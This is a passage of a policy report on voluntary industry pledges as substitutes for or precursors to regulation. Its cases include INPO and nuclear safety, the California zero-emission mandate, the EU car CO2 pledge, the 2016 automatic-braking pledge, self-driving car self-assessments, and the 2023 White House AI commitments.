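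After a visit, the company receives a written report and a numerical score. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes. But chief executives have learned one another's scores at their annual meeting, where INPO's president showed them every company's score by name. The head of a company with a bad score had to sit among people whose own plants depended on the safety of his.

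If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done this by 2007, but the threat was serious because a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, may check the inspection reports at INPO's office for anything that affects whether a plant is insurable.

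Insurance does not always make an industry safer, since a company that can pass on the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can outweigh this effect by inspecting customers, refusing cover or charging careless customers more. He also argues that insurers are most useful against catastrophes, where ordinary market pressure is weak. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a specialised insurer for the few leading AI developers, preferably owned by its customers, but he expects that companies would set one up only if the law required insurance.

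Companies could not safely ignore INPO because it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read its reports on site, and if it discovers a defect that the law requires a plant to report, it must make sure the defect is reported. King and Lenox say that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

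### Why the nuclear companies cooperated

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The United States had other ways to generate electricity, so after another bad accident the public could demand the closure of every reactor. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments regard as essential. A reckless bank therefore does not put all its competitors out of business, and they have less reason to restrain it.

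Nuclear companies also had less to gain from cutting corners, because regulators set the prices they charged. There were far more chemical companies, and they competed with one another. King and Lenox think the main threat to chemical companies was a loss of reputation. A trade association can deal with that by improving public opinion of the industry without reducing its pollution. INPO partly avoids this temptation because it does not promote or lobby for nuclear power.

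Other industries have therefore found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). In the subtitle of his lecture *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, who had run INPO, asked why nobody could replicate it.

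### How good is INPO's record?

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced running constantly at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported that by 2007 the median figure was over 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard academic account, treats the institute as a surprising success.

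The improvement is real, but it is uncertain how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and output had begun to rise before INPO existed, from below 50 percent of capacity in the early 1970s, according to Taylor and Wolak. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run for years with a hidden fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both NRC and INPO inspectors had missed.

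The lack of another major accident is weaker evidence than it seems. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a Washington watchdog group, quotes a critic who said that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about even. The United States has not had one since, but at those odds, twenty years would pass without a severe accident about half the time by luck alone.

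POGO accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself, and the NRC had done so on staff training. In the early 1980s it was considering stricter regulation of training and management, just as INPO and another industry group took up the work themselves, according to a history by the National Academies. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set requirements for training plant staff, but in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing a rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that Nader had founded, sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had wanted binding requirements, and in 1993 the NRC issued a rule that largely followed INPO's existing approach.

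INPO's training programme therefore delayed a binding rule for about eight years and then supplied most of its content. The public probably lost little from the delay, because INPO's system covered every plant and had inspectors. The chemical industry's security code may have delayed a law for about four years, but many plants did not have to follow the code because they were outside the association.

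### When a pledge pays

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a company has a reason to volunteer even if its customers do not care. As a simplified example, suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of doing nothing is 60. If a pledge costs 20 and lowers the chance of the rule to 25 percent, the expected cost falls to 20 plus 25, or 45, and the industry saves 15 by volunteering.

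A pledge pays when it costs less than the cost of the rule multiplied by the drop in the rule's chance of passing. If the rule would cost 100 and had only a 10 percent chance to begin with, a pledge costing 20 would lose money even if it removed the threat completely, because it would save only 10. The same pledge would also lose money if the rule were almost certain to pass and the pledge lowered its chance only from 95 to 85 percent, which again saves 10.

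Two changes to the example make pledges more attractive to companies. If everything a company spends on the pledge also counts towards complying with the rule, the expected cost falls from 45 to 40, because the company no longer pays twice when the rule passes. If companies can instead abandon the pledge halfway, once legislators have dealt with the bill, they spend only 10 and the expected cost falls to 35. The second change is bad for the public, which gets half of what it was promised and may not get the rule either. It would also give companies a reason to scale back, as GM did when it cut its air-bag plans from every car to about 10,000.

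### When the public gains too

Such a bargain can leave both sides better off. Suppose the rule in the example would bring the public benefits worth 200. Without a pledge, the expected benefit is 60 percent of that, or 120. With the pledge, there is a 25 percent chance of the full 200 and a 75 percent chance of the pledge alone. For the public to do as well as it would without the pledge, the pledge must be worth about 93, nearly half as much as the rule, although the pledge costs only a fifth as much. If the industry's savings count as a gain to society, 73 is enough.

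That condition is demanding, but it can be met. The first cuts in pollution are often cheap, and a company may know a better method than a legislature would choose. Citizens also avoid a political fight. But if companies pledge only what they were going to do anyway, the public gains nothing and a rule becomes less likely.

Maxwell and colleagues reach a more favourable result because citizens in their model can measure a company's offer exactly. To deter citizens from seeking regulation, companies must "overinvest", meaning that they control more pollution than they would without that threat, which leaves citizens better off. If citizens or legislators misjudge the offer, however, a company can reduce its risk of regulation just as much without providing the benefits.

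A government may also adopt a voluntary programme because it already lacks the political support to pass a binding rule. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes how a government that cannot pass an environmental tax may instead offer companies advice and good publicity for reaching certain goals, and suggests that such agreements may be "weak tools". In that situation, the programme does not prevent the tax, and it is weak because the companies face little threat of one.

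Maxwell and colleagues found lower toxic releases in states with more members of conservation groups, but the threat of regulation may not be the only reason. Members of these groups are also customers and neighbours, and they may vote for stricter state officials. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency also began asking companies to voluntarily cut the seventeen chemicals in the study, so some of the later reductions may have been a response to that request.

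These findings are consistent with those of King and Lenox. Chemical companies reduced their pollution under pressure from the public and the government, but the companies that signed the code did not reduce it any faster than the others. A legislator deciding whether to wait would learn more from toxic release reports than from the membership list.

### Do pledges lower support for a law?

The favourable result in the model depends on people's ability to tell a generous offer from a poor one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, give detailed results that bear on this. Their main experiments had 7,335 participants in five samples:

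- 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, in 2013
- 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change, in 2014
- 1,708 American adults, weighted to match the population, in 2014
- 923 federal, state and local officials in 2015, and another 608 in 2016

The strict rules covered six subjects and included a ban on selling bluefin tuna and a requirement that all new cars get at least 60 miles per gallon. The researchers measured support on a seven-point scale before and after describing a voluntary scheme, and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. In the tuna scheme, either all or half of the fishing companies agreed to avoid either 40 or 20 percent of the waters where the fish live. In the car scheme, carmakers promised a minimum of either 50 or 40 miles per gallon. The lower promise was close to what the law already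 required of the average new vehicle.

The table shows the change in support for the strict rule. Each participant in these three samples answered questions on three subjects, and the ranges cover the averages for the first, second and third subjects.

| Sample | All companies, demanding scheme | All companies, modest scheme | Half of companies, demanding scheme | Half of companies, modest scheme |
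|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

When every company joined, a modest scheme had well over half the effect of a demanding one. Activists gave companies some credit for promising more, but demanding and modest schemes had about the same effect on the general public. An industry that wanted to calm the public could therefore save money by getting every company to promise very little. Malhotra and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that citizens judge an offer accurately, so an offer that succeeded may not have left them better off.

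The second group of officials heard about schemes with different levels of participation. Support for the rule fell by about 5 points when 75 percent of companies joined, by about 8 when 95 percent did and by about 13 when all of them did. The last 5 percent of companies accounted for about 5 of those 13 points, even though they would add little to the protection of fish or bees.

The measured effect of schemes that only half the companies joined is probably too low, because most participants read about two schemes for each subject and could compare them, while in real life people usually hear about only one. When participants read about such a scheme first, it lowered support for regulation by 6 to 8 points among Audubon's supporters and by 3 or 4 points among petition signers and officials. Partial schemes therefore seem to have some effect, though much less than complete ones.

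Asking the same person twice could also have affected the answers. In 2018 the researchers ran two more experiments, with about 2,000 people each, in which some participants never answered the first question. The effects were nearly the same.

The larger weakness is that the schemes were hypothetical. Respondents had to assume that the companies had made the change, so they didn't have to judge whether the companies would keep their word. They didn't hear environmental groups dismiss the offer as a trick or read a year later that the companies had dropped it. The rules were also drastic, often outright bans, and a voluntary scheme might do less to reduce support for a mild requirement such as publishing test results. Most of the officials who responded worked in local government, and few could have voted on a national law. Only 9 percent of those invited in 2015 and 6 percent in 2016 completed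 the survey.

Dana and Nadler found that a company's action can also increase support for legislation. The results may differ because Malhotra and colleagues described companies as solving a problem across an industry, whereas an announcement by one company may alert people to a problem they had not thought about.

### Surveys about AI

Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on AI companies' pledges. Existing surveys instead mostly measure which kind of regulation people prefer. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an American AI policy group, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

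The closest academic study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries to choose between possible systems of regulation whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, though Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

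Despite such answers, AI pledges could still reduce support for a law. A person can prefer a requirement to a pledge when offered both, and still feel less need for the requirement after every company has signed a pledge. The AIPI poll provides weak evidence of this, since support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the question offered standards as an alternative. The evidence is weak because those standards could be mandatory, and a ban on data centers is much more drastic than a safety law for AI models.

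*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people who trust AI highly may be less supportive of government intervention. A safety demonstration that increased trust might therefore weaken support for a law, but a survey that measures both attitudes at once cannot show that one causes the other. In 2023, after the White House announced the first AI pledges, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* found that most Americans supported the commitments, while many distrusted the companies making them. An experiment could test whether pledges weaken support for a law by describing them to a random half of the participants before asking all of them about the law.

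## Electric, low-emission and self-driving cars: when showcases led to rules, 1990 to 2026

General Motors' air-bag cars gave regulators a reason to wait. In 1990 GM showed a different prototype, and within nine months California used it to justify one of the most demanding rules carmakers had ever faced.

### GM's Impact and California's mandate

GM unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric car, at the Los Angeles Auto Show on January 3, 1990. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said it could reach 60 mph in 8 seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. On September 28 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, adopted a quota for cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars had to make up 2 percent of the seven largest carmakers' sales of cars and small trucks in California from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003.

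Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, found that CARB had the idea before Smith's announcement, which many people believe inspired it. They drew on the hearing transcripts and about 50 interviews with participants. Los Angeles had exceeded the federal ozone limit on 176 days in 1988, and California risked losing federal money for roads. Don Drachand, who ran CARB's work on vehicle emissions, had decided, possibly as early as 1988, that some cars would eventually have to produce no emissions, partly because petrol cars pollute more as they age.

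But Drachand's staff had also reported that battery cars did not offer much promise, and their early drafts of the rule let companies meet a standard for very clean vehicles with electric cars or by other means. After Drachand and his colleagues drove the Impact at a GM event and were extremely impressed, they pushed for a quota for electric cars.

CARB also needed GM's Impact because the law required it to show that its rules were feasible. Its staff told the September hearing that commercially viable cars like the Impact should be available by 1998, and it wrote in official documents that GM planned to introduce the car by 1996. After consulting engineers at Aerovironment, which had helped GM develop the Impact, CARB estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, or at most $3,500 more.

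These claims went further than Smith's own. He had said that GM was about two-thirds of the way to a marketable car, and that owners would have to replace the batteries every 20,000 miles for about $1,500. Andrew Wortman, a CARB board member with a background in industry, told the hearing that the real cost would be $3,000 to $4,000 every 15 months. Nobody seconded his motion to remove the quota. CARB had not studied how many people would buy a car with a short range, and the safety prototypes of the 1970s had also left the question of demand open.

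The Impact also made the quota harder to oppose. GM could not easily call electric cars impossible. Ford and Chrysler privately thought GM was overselling the Impact, but they saw that CARB took it seriously and decided it would be unwise to oppose the quota strongly. The carmakers also had more urgent worries. The quota was a small part of a large package, it would not apply for eight years, and CARB had promised to review it every two years. GM's managers expected to bargain the percentages down. A company that built no electric cars could also pay $5,000 for each missing one, which at the 2 percent stage came to only $100 for every car it sold.

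Collantes and Sperling conclude that GM's apparent intention to sell an electric car was one of several conditions that made the mandate possible. They conducted their interviews more than a decade after the events, and interviewees may have remembered a better story than what happened. But CARB's documents from 1990 cite the Impact repeatedly, so it almost certainly mattered. GM wanted to look like a technological leader and had not asked for a rule. Some of its managers saw at the time that regulators could use the publicity against the company.

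GM's managers were right that they could negotiate. In March 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10 percent quota for 2003. In exchange, the seven carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 battery cars on the road over three years as a demonstration, and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide. The original quota would have required roughly 20,000 electric cars a year. Like Coleman in 1977, CARB had in effect traded a mandate for a demonstration fleet, but this time the mandate had already been adopted.

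GM began leasing the EV1, the production version of the Impact, that December. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* reported then that California would need 800,000 exhaust-free cars by 2010 to meet its clean-air deadline. It fell far short. CARB let carmakers meet most of the 2003 quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids, but they still sued. In 2002 a federal judge blocked enforcement for the first two model years, and in 2003 CARB let companies build a small number of fuel-cell cars instead. GM took back its EV1s and crushed most of them.

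Sperling, who joined CARB's board in 2007, told KQED's *California's "Clean Car" Rules* that the targets had not been met but that the mandate had made carmakers think about electric drive. California later raised the quota to 100 percent of new cars by 2035. In 2025 Congress voted to withdraw the federal permission this rule depended on, and California is challenging this federal preemption in court.

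### Europe's 140 grams

The European Union first relied on carmakers' pledges to cut carbon dioxide emissions. The average new car sold there in 1995 emitted 186 grams per kilometre. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut that by 25 percent, to 140 grams, by 2008, with an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, built its strategy on these promises, better information for buyers, and taxes that favoured efficient cars.

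The carmakers missed the target. The average was 158 grams in 2007, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*, and about 154 in 2008, so the industry had made about 70 percent of the promised cut.

The Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) acknowledge progress towards 140 grams but explain that the EU would not reach its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, more bluntly attributes the law to the recognition that the pledge had failed. The two explanations are compatible, because an industry that was going to miss 140 grams in 2008 was not going to reach 120 by 2012.

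The terms of the pledge made it easy for a single company to do little. The 140-gram target applied to the average across all ACEA members, so a company that kept selling heavy cars could rely on makers of small cars to bring the average down. Transport & Environment (2009) explains that a non-disclosure clause also prevented the EU from publishing each company's results. Transport & Environment published its own annual reports to draw attention to carmakers' progress.

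The 2009 regulation reversed both terms by giving every manufacturer its own target, with a fine for each gram above it, and requiring the EU to publish the results by company. The industry average had to fall to 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. It was below 130 in 2013 and reached about 120 in 2015. The average fell by 2.3 grams a year under the pledge, from 1995 to 2007, and by almost 5 grams a year from 2007 to 2015.

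The law caused only part of that acceleration. Transport & Environment also credits record oil prices and new car taxes for the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008. The official laboratory test also increasingly understated emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42 percent more in 2015. By those estimates, real emissions fell by only about 8 percent between those years, while the official average fell by 30 percent. Carmakers exploited the test's weaknesses under both the pledge and the law.

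The pledge therefore took the place of a law for about eleven years, and the law that followed was weaker than the EU's original goal. It is unknown whether European governments could have agreed on anything stricter in 1998.

### The automatic-braking pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not react. In September 2015 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) challenged carmakers to fit it to every car. Consumer groups wanted a rule instead and petitioned NHTSA for one in January 2016.

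Two months later, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market pledged to make automatic braking standard (NHTSA, *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers*, 2016). The deadline was September 1, 2022, for virtually all cars and light trucks, and three years later for heavier pickups and vans. NHTSA estimated that this was three years faster than a rule could have been, and IIHS calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

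The consumer groups were not satisfied. The Center for Auto Safety (2016) and two other groups wrote to NHTSA in May, and Joan Claybrook, the agency's former head, was one of the signatories. The pledge's "virtually all" meant 95 percent. A company could satisfy the pledge with brakes that slowed a car from 12 mph to 2 mph before a collision, when Honda was already selling cars that could stop completely from 40 mph. The company would not have to recall systems that failed to perform, and it could drop the commitment without telling anyone. NHTSA had estimated in its own research that roughly similar braking systems would save about 40 lives a year. Clarence Ditlow, the Center's director, told the Associated Press that the standards were so low that few if any lives would be saved (*Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, 2016).

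The letter was less fair in accusing NHTSA of negotiating in secret, since the agency had put minutes of the meetings in a public docket. The groups also wrongly predicted that the pledge would freeze the technology at a low level. The technology kept improving, probably because IIHS and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, kept making their ratings stricter. By 2023 most new cars could detect pedestrians, which the pledge did not require.

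NHTSA rejected the petition on January 18, 2017, two days before the Obama administration left office. In the Federal Register (2017), it argued that the industry's voluntary pledge and the agency's own published safety ratings would together produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of a binding rule. It also said that there was no evidence of a market failure for a rule to correct, and that it could start work on a rule later if necessary.

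### Did the carmakers keep it?

Progress was slow at first. NHTSA reported that only four companies had made automatic brakes standard on more than half of their 2017 models. Toyota had them on 56 percent of its vehicles, GM on 20 percent and Ford on 2 percent, while Porsche did not offer them. By December 2022, 15 of the 20 companies had met the target, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

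The other five automakers met the pledge in the following production year, which was on time under the pledge's terms. GM raised the share of its light-duty vehicles with autobrake from 73 to 98 percent in twelve months, and Porsche from 70 to 96. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) raised the institute's estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025. The estimate is based on IIHS research showing that autobrake cuts rear-end crashes by half.

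NHTSA's claim that the pledge was three years faster than a rule can now be roughly checked, because the agency later wrote one. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, and it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, seven years and ten months after the order. If NHTSA had granted the petition in January 2016 and worked at the same pace, the deadline would have fallen in November 2023, about fourteen months after the pledge's. If the agency extends the current deadline to 2031, as it has proposed, the same calculation gives November 2025, about three years after the pledge's deadline, as NHTSA originally estimated.

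The comparison makes the pledge look better than it should, though, because the later rule requires far more. NHTSA could have written a rule as lenient as the pledge much faster. Fourteen months without a rule would have done little harm if the cars that followed had been able to stop from 60 mph.

### The rule, the lawsuit and the new delay

NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024), requires new cars to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Cars must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent 24,000 injuries a year and save at least 360 lives, about nine times its earlier estimate for simple automatic braking.

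| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of each company's | All new cars and light trucks |
| Braking for other vehicles | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Detection by day and night |
| If a car fails | Nothing | Recall, and no legal sale of new cars that do not comply |
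| Deadline | September 2022 | September 2029 |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, but the agency made only small changes. The Alliance sued in January 2025. In its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it cited the pledge to show that carmakers supported automatic braking, and exaggerated the pledge's scope by saying it covered "all new vehicles". Consumer Reports, which had helped monitor the pledge, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

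The industry objected mainly to the ban on any contact. It called this practically impossible with available technology, pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests had met the stopping requirement, and asked for the European standard, which lets a car reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid. NHTSA has since found some support for this objection in preliminary tests of 2025 models, which struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. A system that brakes too readily can also cause a crash. But companies built the tested cars four years before the deadline, and a rule that required only what existing cars could do would achieve very little.

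The court suspended the case in February 2025 at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date applies until the agency takes comments and issues a decision, although its announcement is headlined *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA also asked whether the requirements are practicable, so it may weaken them. The industry welcomed the proposal, and its lawsuit is still pending, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

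Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure supports the claim less than it seems to, because most of those systems were built to work at the pledge's low speeds or do somewhat better. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 360 lives a year, so two model years without it would mean about 720 more deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The number would be lower if many companies complied early.

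The braking pledge first took the place of a rule and later helped lead to one. It gave NHTSA grounds to refuse the 2016 petition, then made basic automatic braking so common that Congress and the agency could argue about how well it had to work. Carmakers did not scale back the pledge when the threat of a rule receded in 2017, but they resisted going further.

### Self-assessments for automated vehicles

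In September 2017 the Department of Transportation issued guidance inviting companies developing self-driving cars to publish a *voluntary safety self-assessment* on twelve topics. These included where and when the system could operate, how it detected other road users, what it did when something failed, and how the company had tested it. The department did not require the assessments, approve them or set a pass mark for any topic.

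That same month the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required developers to submit safety assessments, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Senators objected to the bill for reasons unrelated to the voluntary self-assessments, so there is no good reason to think those assessments stopped it from becoming law.

Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first report in October 2017, and GM followed in January 2018. The reports could help readers understand how a company thought about safety. They described sensors, simulations and test tracks at length, but generally left out how often the system made a dangerous mistake. By late 2019 about 16 companies had published one, while more than 60 had permits to test automated vehicles in California alone.

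Uber had not published a voluntary safety self-assessment when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The car was a Volvo, and Uber had disabled its built-in automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that this system would have prevented 17 of them.

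In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the crash on the inattentive operator and found that Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight had contributed. It recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. The evaluation mattered because Uber published a self-assessment eight months after the crash, and a duty to publish would not by itself have required anyone to check whether its operators were watching the road.

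In 2020 NHTSA started another voluntary scheme, in which companies and states shared information about test sites. Then, on June 29, 2021, it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced driver-assistance systems, or face fines. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day. In 2025 the agency extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

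Regulators soon used the order to catch something a self-assessment would have missed. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise had published a glossy safety report the year before, but a misleading omission in that report would have been much harder to punish.

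Crash reports are also incomplete. Companies may withhold details as confidential, and the order does not require them to report how many miles they drive, so a company with many crashes may simply have many cars. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so researchers can combine it with the compulsory reports to calculate a crash rate, which they could not do from either source alone.

### What outsiders could check

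| Offer | Number and date | Who measured it | What outsiders could learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's Impact, 1990 | No firm promise | GM, though regulators drove the car | How one prototype performed | Helped to bring about a quota, later weakened |
| European carbon dioxide pledge, 1998 | 140 grams by 2008 | Official laboratory test | The industry's average | Missed, at about 154 grams |
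| Automatic-braking pledge, 2016 | 95 percent by August 2023 | Companies, against a test level set by IIHS | Each company's share, in annual reports | Kept by all 20 |
| Self-assessments, 2017 | None | Nobody | What each company chose to describe | About 16 reports by late 2019 |

When a promise has a number and a date, the public can tell if it is broken, which was not true of the self-assessments. But Europe's pledge had both, plus an official test, and still failed. The clearest difference is that anyone could look up how GM or Porsche was doing on automatic braking, whereas such figures were secret under the European pledge. With a year to go, GM was at 73 percent, and anyone could see that most of its rivals had already finished.

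Verification was only partly independent, even for the pledge that carmakers kept. IIHS set the performance standard and tested many cars for its ratings, but each company counted its own vehicles and attested that they met the standard. This seems to have been good enough for a feature that any buyer or journalist could find on a car, but it would work poorly for a property that only the company could observe.

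The braking pledge was also cheap to keep, which could also explain the carmakers' success. The technology was already on sale, it earned cars better safety ratings, and the required performance was low. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a quarter, by contrast, meant redesigning engines and perhaps selling fewer large, profitable cars. Two pledges are too few to separate the effect of publicity from that of cost, but both probably mattered.

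Companies also did little more than they needed to reach the 95 percent figure. At the end of 2023, GM had fitted automatic brakes to 98 percent of its lighter vehicles but only 6 percent of its pickups and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. These heavier vehicles had a later deadline and were too few to pull GM's overall figure below 95 percent.

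## AI companies' pledges to governments, and how far they were kept, 2023 to 2026

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety promises at the White House. The promises included no percentage target or deadline, unlike the carmakers' braking pledge.

### Why the White House asked for pledges

OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier, and Congress was not close to passing an AI law. The administration sought pledges from the companies partly because it worried that regulation might work too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, also stressed speed in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). His colleagues thought the government had made mistakes when social media was new, and he said it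 must not "chase this technology". But he said only legislation could pay for expert staff, give regulators authority over the companies and "hardwire" the promises so that they lasted.

Coleman asked carmakers for an air-bag demonstration in 1976 because he had decided against a mandate. Biden's staff, by contrast, said they wanted a law as well as pledges, and were already preparing an executive order. Biden called the pledges "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

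### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. test models by *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, for dangers such as weapons development, hacking and models that copy themselves
2. work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments
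3. protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish a report on each major new model, covering its abilities, its limits and its safety tests
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
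8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. When the companies signed, these promises therefore covered no released model. The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the promises would eventually cover almost every important new model as the technology improved. If it meant the date of each release, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to red-team a model or publish a report. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best, so staying behind the leader would not exempt them.

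The companies stated that they "intend" to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Under the air-bag contracts of 1977, by contrast, carmakers could withdraw as soon as the government proposed a rule. The AI companies did not make their pledges conditional on the government refraining from regulation, and the preface calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. On paper, then, the pledges were meant to lead to a law, as the rehearsal reading would predict.

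The preface describes the administration's plans, so the companies did not promise to support any law. The word "intend" is not binding, and the text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count as regulation.

### Building block or blocker?

Critics mostly objected to what the pledges lacked. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). EPIC (2023), a privacy group, said voluntary commitments were not enough. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact plan for enforcing the pledges.

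Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, predicted that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit" to, because the results might affect their business models (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*).

Ee and O'Brien, who asked whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation, pointed to several gaps. The pledges did not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. They also did not cover when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which Meta and most of the other companies disagreed about. The watermarking pledge left out text, although people can spread disinformation in writing too.

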